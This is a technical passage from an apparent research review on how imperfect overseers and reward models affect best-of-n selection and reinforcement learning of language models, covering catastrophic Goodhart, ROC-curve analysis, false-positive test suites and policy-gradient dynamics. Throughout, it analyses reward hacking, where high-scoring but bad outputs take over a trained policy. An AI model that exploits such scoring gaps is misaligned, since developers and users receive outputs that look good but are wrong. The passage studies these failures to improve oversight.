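The hacks barely change the usual measures. The overall correlation falls only from 0.70 to 0.68, because a correlation weights outputs by how often they occur, and hacks are one output in a thousand. They therefore have little effect even when their scores are extreme. Pairwise accuracy falls by about 0.15 percentage points, from 74.7% to 74.5%, since only one pair in 500 includes a hack.

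At n = 16, however, the hacks hardly matter, and raising r from 0.7 to 0.75 would help more than removing them. A rare error becomes important when n approaches one over its frequency, or at a smaller n if the error is severe.

### Heavy-tailed score errors

An overseer whose errors are occasionally enormous can fail in a similar way without any particular kind of hack. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the gold score and X is the error.

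An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, the product of eᵗˣ and this probability grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose a developer keeps only outputs with a proxy score above some high cutoff, and errors are independent of gold scores. An output with gold score v passes if its error exceeds the cutoff minus v, so a better output can pass with a smaller error. How much this raises its chance of passing depends on the tail of the error distribution. The table gives the factor by which the chance of passing rises when v increases from 0 to 1.

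| Distribution of errors | Cutoff of 10 | Cutoff of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | about 15,000 | over 10⁴³ |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (tail falls as 1/x³) | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With normally distributed errors, a stricter cutoff favors good outputs more and more strongly. With exponential errors, good outputs' advantage stays constant, so beyond some point a stricter cutoff no longer improves quality. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears, because nearly every output that passes a very high cutoff does so through one huge error, and bad outputs are about as likely to have such an error as good ones.

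Kwa and his co-authors make this precise in two theorems, both of which assume that V and X are independent. The heavy-tailed theorem also assumes that V has a finite mean, that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by a factor that grows slightly faster than the cutoff, and that X is subexponential. This last condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one large error. Under these assumptions, the average gold score of the outputs that pass the cutoff returns to the average over all outputs as the cutoff rises. In the light-tailed theorem, if the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average gold score of the outputs that pass grows without limit.

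Best-of-n with a large n behaves much like a high cutoff. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with several kinds of error and six levels of correlation between the proxy and gold scores. With normal errors, the gold score never fell as n grew. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levelled off. The heavy-tailed errors came from Student's t distribution, whose tails are heavier with fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the gold score eventually fell at all six correlations, though later and by less when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, it did not fall by n = 512, even though this distribution is also heavy-tailed. A downturn that the theorems predict can therefore be too far off to matter at any n that a developer would use.

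If the overseer's errors are independent of quality, heavy-tailed errors can at worst make best-of-n no better than random selection, leaving the developer with average outputs. *Whether or Where?* also reports simulations in which the typical size of the error varied between outputs. In the simulation with the largest fall in quality, best-of-n did worse than random selection. In one setting where best-of-n failed, the overseer's rank accuracy was still 0.828.

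### Catastrophic Goodhart and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues' best-known theorem is about policies that a developer keeps close to the starting policy. If the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is another policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. They prove this by making outputs with extremely high proxy scores slightly more common.

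For example, suppose that one output in a trillion scores above 10,000, as with the 1/x³ tail above. A new policy that produces such outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, roughly a tenth of the value for best-of-2. The score increase is proportional to the cutoff, but the KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of how rare the outputs were under the original policy. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than the cutoff.

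If gold scores are light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one must have nearly the same average gold score. The proxy score can then be arbitrarily high while the gold score is no better than before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, but it also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence will grow. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the gold score without limit when errors and gold scores are light-tailed and independent and gold scores have no upper limit.

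Best-of-n needs many draws to concentrate on extreme outputs. To return a one-in-a-trillion output 0.1% of the time, it would need about a billion draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for scores whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, the average score of best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). This class includes heavy-tailed distributions when θ is below 1, but not power laws. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for these scores. The bound only limits how fast the score can grow, so the gold score can still drift back to average at large n.

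Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding does not help best-of-n, because squeezing the scores into a fixed range without creating ties leaves their order, and therefore the selected output, unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that returned the best one 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the original policy to gain a few hundredths of a point, whereas the exploitation in the theorem achieves large gains with very little movement.

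These tests are evidence against heavy tails as an explanation of ordinary overoptimization. They cannot rule out rare hacks, since 16,000 samples would probably miss an output that occurs once in a million. They also measured the whole score rather than the error, although a light-tailed score usually means light-tailed errors.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorems seem to predict that more selection always helps, yet Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors are not independent of quality. In their example, gold scores are standard normal. The overseer perfectly judges outputs with gold scores outside the range from −1 to 1, but adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2 to the scores of the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every gold score, but as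 the cutoff rises, the average gold score of the outputs that pass it tends to zero, the same as for a random output.

This happens because the middling outputs have the most variable scores, so they fill the top of the proxy ranking. Among outputs with a proxy score of 3, about 91% are middling ones that scored high by chance, and the rest are excellent. From the overall correlation of 0.52, the normal model would predict steady gains at every n.

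The example is a problem for any version of the claim that defines the best outputs by gold score. The overseer makes no mistakes about the 16% of outputs with the highest gold scores, but its mistakes about middling outputs still ruin the selection. A developer could detect the problem by measuring accuracy on outputs with high proxy scores, but fixing it would require improving the overseer's judgement of middling outputs, where the errors originate.

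### Right-or-wrong outputs and the ROC curve

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly how the accuracy of best-of-n depends on the overseer for questions with right and wrong answers. For a single question, accuracy depends only on the policy's base accuracy π (the share of its answers that are right) and the overseer's ROC curve. At a given threshold, the curve's true positive rate T is the share of right answers that pass, and its false positive rate F is the share of wrong answers that pass. At the origin, the threshold is so high that nothing passes.

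Among the answers above a threshold, the share that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

As the threshold rises, T and F both shrink towards zero, and if the curve is smooth near the origin, T/F approaches its slope there, s. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by F gives the limiting accuracy:

πs / (πs + 1 − π).

With a large n, the winner nearly always comes from the extreme top of the scores, so best-of-n has the same limit. The odds that the winner is right approach the slope s times the odds for a random answer. If π = 0.3, a random answer has odds of 3 to 7 of being right. A slope of 10 raises these to 30 to 7, an accuracy of 0.81, while a slope of 2 raises them to 6 to 7, an accuracy of 0.46. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the accuracy approaches 1.

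At n = 2, the winner is right if both answers are right, or if exactly one is right and it gets the higher score. The accuracy is therefore π² + 2π(1 − π)A, where A is the area under the curve, which is the overseer's accuracy on right-wrong pairs. As with Judges T and B, best-of-2 accuracy depends on the overseer only through A, so the slope at the origin has no special role.

Two overseers with the same area can therefore start out equal and end up far apart. Suppose that Overseer P puts 56% of right answers and 5.6% of wrong ones in a top group, and that Overseer Q puts all the right answers and half the wrong ones in its top group. Neither can tell right from wrong within a group. Both have an area of 0.75, but P has a slope of 10 at the origin and Q a slope of 2. With a base accuracy of 30%, Dorner and colleagues' general formula gives:

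| Answers drawn (n) | Accuracy with Overseer P | Accuracy with Overseer Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 79% | 46% |
| Limit | 81% | 46% |

Q never gives a low score to a right answer, so it would be the better overseer for discarding bad answers, but it is much worse for picking the best of 16.

Best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere as one moves away from the origin. Some high-scoring answers are then less likely to be right than answers that score slightly lower. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how this can happen with normally distributed scores if wrong answers' scores vary more than right answers' scores. For example, suppose half the answers are right, right answers' scores have a mean of 1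 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The overseer then scores the right answer higher in 71% of right-wrong pairs. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but one that scores 5 is right only 12% of the time, and best-of-n accuracy tends to zero as n grows.

### Why results at small n do not predict results at large n

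Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, developers cannot test an overseer with a few draws per question and extrapolate to its accuracy at larger n. If the overseer's accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as n grows, then whatever its accuracies up to some n, other overseers can match them as closely as one likes but have a limit of 0% or 100%.

The proof changes only a tiny part of the ROC curve next to the origin. If Overseer P scored one in every 10,000 wrong answers above every right answer, accuracy would fall by at most about 0.1 percentage points at any n up to 16. By n = 10,000, the chance of drawing such an answer would be about 50%, so accuracy would fall from 81% to about 40%, and it would continue towards zero as n grew. If Overseer P instead scored one in every 10,000 right answers above every wrong one, accuracy would approach 100%. Both changes have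 almost no effect on accuracy at small n because the highest-scoring of a few answers rarely comes from so close to the origin.

If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as n grows, so the accuracy already measured is a lower bound. Concavity doesn't give a useful upper bound, though, because overseers with concave curves can also match the measurements and approach 100% accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder ones. Models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote the answers, and other models from these families reasoned through each answer and scored it from 0 to 10. For a few GSM8K questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, estimated each judge's ROC curve, and used it to predict the accuracy of best-of-n. The predictions were very close to the simulated results, partly because the researchers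 used the same 1,000 answers for both. The test therefore confirms the formula but does not show how well a curve estimated from one sample would predict results on another.

On one of these questions, several judges gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Similarly, when Qwen3-1.7B answered the whole GSM8K test set, the judges Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy with few draws but noticeably different accuracy with more.

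On both datasets, rejection sampling, which draws answers until one passes a score threshold, was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but the advantage disappeared as the number of draws grew. The theory predicts this advantage for a single question when the ROC curve is concave, and it predicts that both methods approach the same accuracy as draws increase. Changing the selection method can therefore save computation, but only a better overseer or a better policy can raise the final accuracy.

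### False positives as a ceiling on resampling

Many overseers, such as test suites, only accept or reject. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyze what happens when a developer keeps drawing until the overseer accepts an output. When nothing restricts how far selection may move the output distribution, their result implies that

recovery = π(T − F) / (share of outputs accepted),

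where T and F are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. The difference T − F, known as Youden's index, is a common summary of a test's accuracy, but it isn't enough to predict the result. With π = 0.3, a test suite that accepts half the right outputs and none of the wrong ones has full recovery. A suite that accepts all the right outputs and half the wrong ones has the same index, 0.5, but a recovery of only 0.23. The strict suite needs 6.7 draws on average and the lenient one 1.5, so the developer pays for the better result with computation.

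Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much false positives matter in programming. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks whose original unit tests check only a few cases. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly converted every number to an integer but passed because the original tests contained only integers.

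The researchers used the original tests as the overseer. Their gold standard was HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They collected at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then calculated what share of the solutions that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. Averaged over tasks, this share is the accuracy of a developer who can resample without limit until a solution passes the original tests.

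Weaker models had lower ceilings, because more of their passing solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited resampling, many could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct.

A simple model in the paper explains why false positives become more common with each attempt. Its parameters come from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 per attempt, and hard tasks with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct solution but also a quarter of wrong ones. The following figures, as shares of all tasks, follow from these parameters:

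| Attempt | Accepts a correct solution | Accepts a wrong solution | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| All attempts, without limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 72% |

The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, so 83% of the tasks that reach a second attempt are hard. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts and leave the remaining tasks unsolved.

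Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in the actual solutions. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even ignoring the expense of generating attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Without a penalty for wrong solutions, more attempts never hurt in this setting, though false positives still limit how much they can help.

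The size of the ceiling is specific to these models and to tests that people wrote in advance, since the researchers did not study tests written by language models. They also assumed that any solution that passed the extended tests was correct, so the true ceilings may be lower.

In the ROC formula, this test suite has a slope of T/F = 1/0.25 = 4. If it caught 95% of wrong solutions instead of 75%, its slope would be 20, and the ceiling in the model would rise from 72% to 89%. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the ceiling. If the original suite also rejected half of all correct solutions, its slope would fall to 2 and the ceiling to 64%, because each extra attempt would give another wrong solution a chance to pass. With a perfect proof checker, rejecting correct solutions would only mean more attempts.

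## Theory of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards

Best-of-n always picks from the starting policy's outputs, however many it draws. Reinforcement learning changes the policy during training, so an overseer's mistakes can affect both the final policy and how quickly training reaches it. Theory about the final policy largely supports the claim that accuracy on the best-scoring outputs matters most, but theory about training speed gives more weight to middling outputs and to how widely the scores are spread.

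### The optimum under a KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues begin with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(proxy score/β). They assume that gold scores under the starting policy are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an output with a gold score of 0.9 is better than 90% of that policy's outputs. The trained policy's average gold score is therefore its win rate, the chance that one of its outputs beats a random one from the starting policy. They also assume that the proxy score is a function f of the gold score alone, and that f only rearranges the scores, so proxy scores under the starting policy are also spread evenly from 0 to 1.

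If R is the gold score of a random output from the starting policy, the trained policy's average gold score is

E[R × exp(f(R)/β)] / E[exp(f(R)/β)].

Now write u for the proxy score f(R). Because u is uniform, both averages become integrals over u from 0 to 1, and an output with proxy score u has gold score f⁻¹(u). The denominator works out to β(e^(1/β) − 1), which gives the theorem:

average gold score = ∫ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

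The KL divergence depends only on the distribution of u, so at a given β it is the same for every overseer of this kind. When β is small, it is about −1 − log β, or 2.0 nats at β = 0.05.

Errors in ranking the top outputs matter more because of the factor e^(u/β). Suppose one overseer reverses the order of the top tenth of outputs and another reverses the bottom tenth. The errors have the same shape, but the first is 0.9 higher in u, so it lowers the gold score e^(0.9/β) times as much. That is about 6 times as much at β = 0.5 and 66 million times at β = 0.05.

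### What errors at the top can cost

An error at the top can be much worse than an error at the bottom and still not be severe. The table applies the theorem to an overseer without errors and to three overseers with different errors.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | No errors | Top tenth reversed | Bottom nine-tenths reversed | Worst 2% scored above everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
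| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | unlimited | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.02 |

Reversing the order of the top tenth of outputs lowers the win rate from 0.95 to 0.92 at β = 0.05, and from 1 to 0.9 in the limit. No other rearrangement within the top tenth can lower it more, because such a rearrangement changes each output's score by at most 0.1.

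*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang and colleagues) makes a stronger claim. The caption to its plot of win rate against KL divergence states that inaccuracy in the high-value region "causes performance to collapse". But a reversed ranking of the best outputs would have to cover more than half of all outputs before unlimited training did worse than no training. Smaller losses could still be serious, because uniform gold scores hide any large differences in quality among the best outputs. If only the top few proofs are correct, for example, a loss of 0.1 in win rate could matter a lot.

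A real collapse requires bad outputs with top scores, as in the last column. The theorem weights errors by proxy score, so scoring these outputs highly counts as an error at the top. Yet the overseer ranks the other 98% of outputs correctly, including all the best ones. This contradicts the conclusion that ranking high-quality outputs correctly is enough to guide training, because the overseer must also keep bad outputs from scoring above them.

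An overseer that meets both conditions for the top tenth, but reverses everything below, does nearly as well as a perfect one at β = 0.02. It does badly with less training. At β = 0.2, which moves the policy about as far as best-of-4, the result is slightly worse than the starting policy's 0.5. Reversing the bottom nine-tenths does more harm than reversing the top tenth until the KL divergence reaches about 2.4 nats, though it is also a much bigger error. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim of near-optimal results from a correct top tenth to moderate KL divergence, and find that ordering the top 40% correctly is nearly optimal throughout.

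The assumptions leave out some important errors. If the proxy score is a function of the gold score, two equally good outputs always get the same proxy score, so the model cannot represent an overseer that is noisier about middling outputs than about others. The model also excludes heavy-tailed scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* explains that, with such scores, exponential weighting can put a disproportionate share of probability on extreme outputs.

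The second assumption also fixes the spread of the scores. Suppose an overseer ranks every output correctly but squeezes its scores into the range from 0 to 0.1. Training at β = 0.05 then produces the same policy that full-range scores would produce at β = 0.5, so the win rate falls from 0.95 to 0.66. A developer who noticed this could correct it by lowering β.

### Rare outputs at the optimum

The optimum depends on the starting policy because the formula multiplies that policy's probabilities. *SAGE* (2026) bounds the change for scores between 0 and some maximum. If the starting policy earns a score above 0 with probability p, moving from that policy to the optimum shifts at most (e^(maximum/β) − 1) × p of the total probability.

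For example, suppose a test suite gives 1 to passing outputs and 0 to the rest, and one output in a million passes. At β = 0.1, the bound is 2.2%, so the policy hardly changes. At β = 0.05, the bound is too loose to be useful, but in the exact solution 99.8% of outputs pass. If those passes are false positives, halving the penalty is enough to make almost all of the policy's outputs wrong.

### How policy gradients move probability

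Training moves toward such an optimum in small steps and may stop long before reaching it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies these steps for policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, which adjust the model in the direction that raises the average proxy score fastest.

In the simplest version of their model, there is one prompt, and each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit. An output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. With exact gradients and very small steps, training changes each logit at the rate

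probability of the output × (its proxy score − the average proxy score).

The term in brackets is the output's advantage. Common outputs therefore get a much stronger push than rare ones with the same advantage.

In Gans's three-output example, without a KL penalty, the hack starts with a slightly larger advantage than the good output. But the good output is 24.5 times as common, so its logit grows about 19 times as fast. By the time 90% of outputs are good, the hack has fallen from 2% of outputs to about 1.2%. The hack still takes over eventually because it has the highest score, but this takes more than a hundred times as long. A developer who stopped training around the time when most outputs are good would therefore have a better policy than the one training eventually reaches.

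### Errors that hardly matter in a short run

Shang and colleagues call an error benign if it has little effect on how the gold score rises during training. They identify two kinds.

An output that scores below the starting policy's average has a negative advantage. The average proxy score never falls in this model, so the advantage stays negative, and the output's own contribution always pushes its logit down. How far below average the overseer scores it usually makes little difference. The exception is when the output is actually the best one available, because training then suppresses what the developer wanted.

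Errors on improbable outputs are also harmless for a time. Shang and colleagues prove that if two overseers disagree only about a rare enough set of outputs, the policies they train stay close together for any chosen length of training. The outputs must be exponentially rarer for longer training, so the guarantee does not last forever. The result holds even with exact gradients, where every output affects every update. In practice, training samples a limited number of outputs and may never encounter a very rare one.

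With only two outputs, an ordinary one and a hack with a higher proxy score, the equation for how long the hack takes to reach 50% probability can be solved. A hack that starts at 0.1% takes 9.4 times as long as one that starts at 1%. At the KL-penalized optimum, the rarer hack reaches 50% at a β only about a third lower than the more common one needs. A low starting probability therefore gives much more protection during a short training run than at the optimum.

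GRPO weakens this protection by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives an equation for GRPO with exact averages. For the two outputs, the equation implies that the rarer hack takes only 3.2 times as long as the more common one. In a single-prompt model, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the order of events, but it speeds up the late phase, when most scores are nearly equal and the hack takes over.

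### Middling outputs that stall training

Because the push on an output depends on its probability, a common output of middling quality can take probability from a rare excellent one even when the overseer scores both correctly. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a score of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A middling output has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs with scores of −1 share the rest. The average score is 0, so the middling output's logit starts to grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best output's at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best output initially becomes rarer.

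Once nearly all outputs are middling, the average score is close to 0.8, so the middling output has almost no advantage. The best output is too rare for training to raise its probability much. Training therefore stalls, although it would eventually reach the best output.

Now suppose the overseer wrongly gives the middling output a reward of −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, only the best output has a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error, because the gold score reaches a high level sooner than it would with a perfect overseer.

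Their main theorem shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. With correct scores, the time needed to get close to the best gold score is at least proportional to p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's starting probability. If the middling output is scored as bad, the time is at most proportional to 1/p. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p falls, but their ratio grows slowly, only doubling when the best output becomes 10,000 times rarer. The actual delay may be longer than the bounds guarantee.

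The theorem assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and unrelated outputs. It also requires bad outputs to be fairly uncommon at the start, at no more than 8% of the total when the middling score is 0.8. In the simulations, they make up 35% to 45%, so the stall does not seem to depend on this condition. The stall also appears when Shang and colleagues estimate the gradient from sampled outputs.

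In a real model, making one output more likely also affects the probability of similar ones. If the middling output shares features with the best output, reinforcing it can make the best output more likely too, and when the two are extremely similar, training may even require the middling output to score reasonably well. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall gets worse and can become permanent. For example, reinforcing a proof with one gap might lead the policy towards a complete proof, while reinforcing a polite refusal to attempt the problem might lead it away from one.

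The same mechanism makes some scoring errors harmful even though they never give a bad output the highest score. Training can stall on a bad output if it is more common than the best output and the overseer scores it above average but below the best. An auditor who checked only the highest-scored outputs would miss these errors. This is the clearest theoretical objection to the simple version of the claim.

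### Changing how much the top counts

The algorithm affects how easily training stalls. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average score with an objective that gives more weight to score levels the policy rarely reaches. The method, TailRL, takes the logarithm of the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, and averages it over all possible thresholds. The gradient of this objective is the sum, over all k, of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best-of-k score.

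In practice, TailRL splits one unit of credit for each score threshold equally among the outputs in the group that score above it. In a group of 64 where one output scores 1, 32 score 0.8 and 31 score 0, ordinary training gives the best output 1.5 times the advantage of an output that scores 0.8. TailRL gives it 24 times the advantage, because the best output alone gets the credit for all thresholds between 0.8 and 1.

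Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on tasks that included making programs run faster. GRPO and RLOO, another policy gradient method, learned to copy the original program, a safe but mediocre answer. TailRL's policy found programs that ran 7.7 times as fast, taking the best of 1,024 attempts. On a maze task, TailRL also learned from starting policies that succeeded only 0.01% of the time, where methods that maximize the average score failed.

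The researchers treated the rewards in these tests as correct. If the top output in the group of 64 were a false positive, it would get the same 24-fold advantage. Accuracy on the top-scoring outputs therefore matters more when an algorithm avoids stalling on middling outputs in this way.

### Partial credit for half-correct answers

Shang and colleagues tested whether middling scores stall the training of real language models. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of requests to chatbots, and added two instructions from the IFBench benchmark to each. The instructions included starting the response with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A response counted as correct only if it followed both instructions.

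They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, drawing 96 answers per prompt. One overseer gave half a point for each instruction that an answer followed. The other gave one point only if the answer followed both. Both overseers gave their highest score to the same answers, so they were equally accurate on the best-scoring answers.

When the policy followed one instruction much more often than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing overseer could teach it both. When the policy was about equally likely to follow either instruction, both overseers tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gave similar results.

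However, all-or-nothing scoring was unreliable. In the main setting, the policy learned to follow both instructions in only about half the runs and learned neither in the rest. If no sampled answer follows both instructions, training has nothing to reinforce. Small differences in GPU calculations were enough to change the outcome, even with the same random seed.

For other pairs, partial credit taught both instructions quickly even though their starting probabilities differed greatly, and for some of these the all-or-nothing overseer failed. One such pair asked for a response that started with a verb and for a list of multiples of 7. Starting probabilities alone therefore do not predict which overseer will work better. Shang and colleagues cite another study in which, when almost no answers were fully correct at the start, beginning with partial credit and switching later to all-or-nothing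 scoring worked better than all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

### Accurate overseers that teach slowly

An overseer can also slow training by giving all the policy's likely outputs nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the variance of the proxy score among the policy's outputs for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor can't infer their variance from it.

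If the likely outputs have almost equal scores, their advantages are close to zero and the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The proof holds for any language model that generates text token by token in the standard way, and for both the gold score and the proxy score.

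An overseer with perfect accuracy can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each output, an overseer with almost no pairwise accuracy can improve the policy much faster. Their inaccurate overseer gives one good output a score far above all the others. With N possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 2/N, the share of pairs that include any given output. So pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of how fast the policy improves here. But the output this overseer scores highest is good, so the theorem is not an argument against measuring accuracy on the highest-scoring outputs.

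The best overseer also depends on the starting policy. Suppose two overseers each give a high score to a different excellent output and the same low score to everything else. The policy learns quickly from an overseer if it already produces that overseer's high-scoring output reasonably often, and very slowly if it almost never does.

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models with variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and pairwise accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own outputs. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the differences between its scores, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes over the training prompts, training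 on one of the first five also worked better than training on ArmoRM, which had a variance of 0.26.

Across the six reward models, the gain in gold score after one epoch had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy when accuracy was measured on outputs from both the policy and UltraFeedback. Because there were only six models, and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

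High variance did not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy score but not in gold score, because it was inaccurate. In the first experiment, too, the gold score stopped rising earlier under the proxy reward models than under ArmoRM, and could fall with enough training.

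Low variance should matter less under GRPO if an overseer shrinks all score differences equally, because dividing by the group's standard deviation restores them. The division does not help if the overseer scores good and excellent outputs almost the same but scores a few terrible ones much lower. The terrible outputs then determine the standard deviation, so the difference between good and excellent outputs stays small.

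### Pass/fail overseers with random errors

In theory, false positives can do less harm than one might expect when the overseer only accepts or rejects outputs. As before, T is the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If the overseer's errors depend only on whether an output is right, a wrong output's average score is F and a right output's is F + (T − F). *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group average removes F and leaves the correct training signal multiplied by T − F.

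Rad and colleagues work out what this implies for GRPO. If T − F is positive, the share of wrong outputs falls towards zero, and the errors affect only how fast this happens. If T − F is negative, the share of wrong outputs grows until they dominate. Training can never find a kind of solution that the starting policy cannot produce. In experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks, they added random errors to the test results, and accuracy rose during training when T − F was positive and fell when it was negative.

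This is very different from resampling. A strict test suite that accepts half of the right outputs and none of the wrong ones has the same T − F as a lenient one that accepts all of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, but the strict suite does far better in resampling. In the training model, both lead to a policy that is always right, and late in training the lenient suite does so faster. The share of wrong outputs then falls in proportion to 1/t² with the lenient suite and 1/t with the strict one, where t is training time. By that point, the lenient suite accepts nearly everything, and the few outputs it rejects are all wrong. The strict suite still rejects half of the right outputs, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

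The assumption about errors is critical because it makes each wrong output less likely to pass than each right one. Errors in real test suites are usually the same every time. If a particular wrong program always passes, training cannot distinguish it from a right one. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training eventually concentrates on whichever right solution was most common at the start. It could therefore concentrate on a wrong program that always passes, if that program was the most common at the start, even when T − F is high on average.

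*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides some evidence from test suites with naturally occurring gaps. As Rad and colleagues' model predicts, false positives did not become more common overall during training, but in two of the three families of runs their share stayed flat instead of falling. Nearly half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks, which an average over all tasks would not have shown.

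### When the endpoint matters more than the path

In both theories, errors on outputs with low proxy scores rarely do much harm, and a bad output with the highest score can come to dominate the policy's outputs if the starting policy ever produces it and the optimization is strong enough. The theories differ mainly on outputs with middling scores, because the theory of the KL-penalized optimum limits how far the policy moves, while the theory of policy gradients limits how long training lasts.

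An overseer's error can raise the average gold score, but not above what a perfect overseer could reach at the same KL divergence, because weighting outputs by exp(gold score/β) gives the highest average gold score possible at that distance. In the simulation with the middling output, scoring that output as −1 raises the average gold score at β = 0.2 from 0.84 to 0.999, but it also moves the policy 3.0 nats instead of 0.7. The error helps only by using more KL divergence, and a developer with a perfect overseer could do at least as well at the same distance by lowering β. When training time is the limit, however, the error can bring a real gain.

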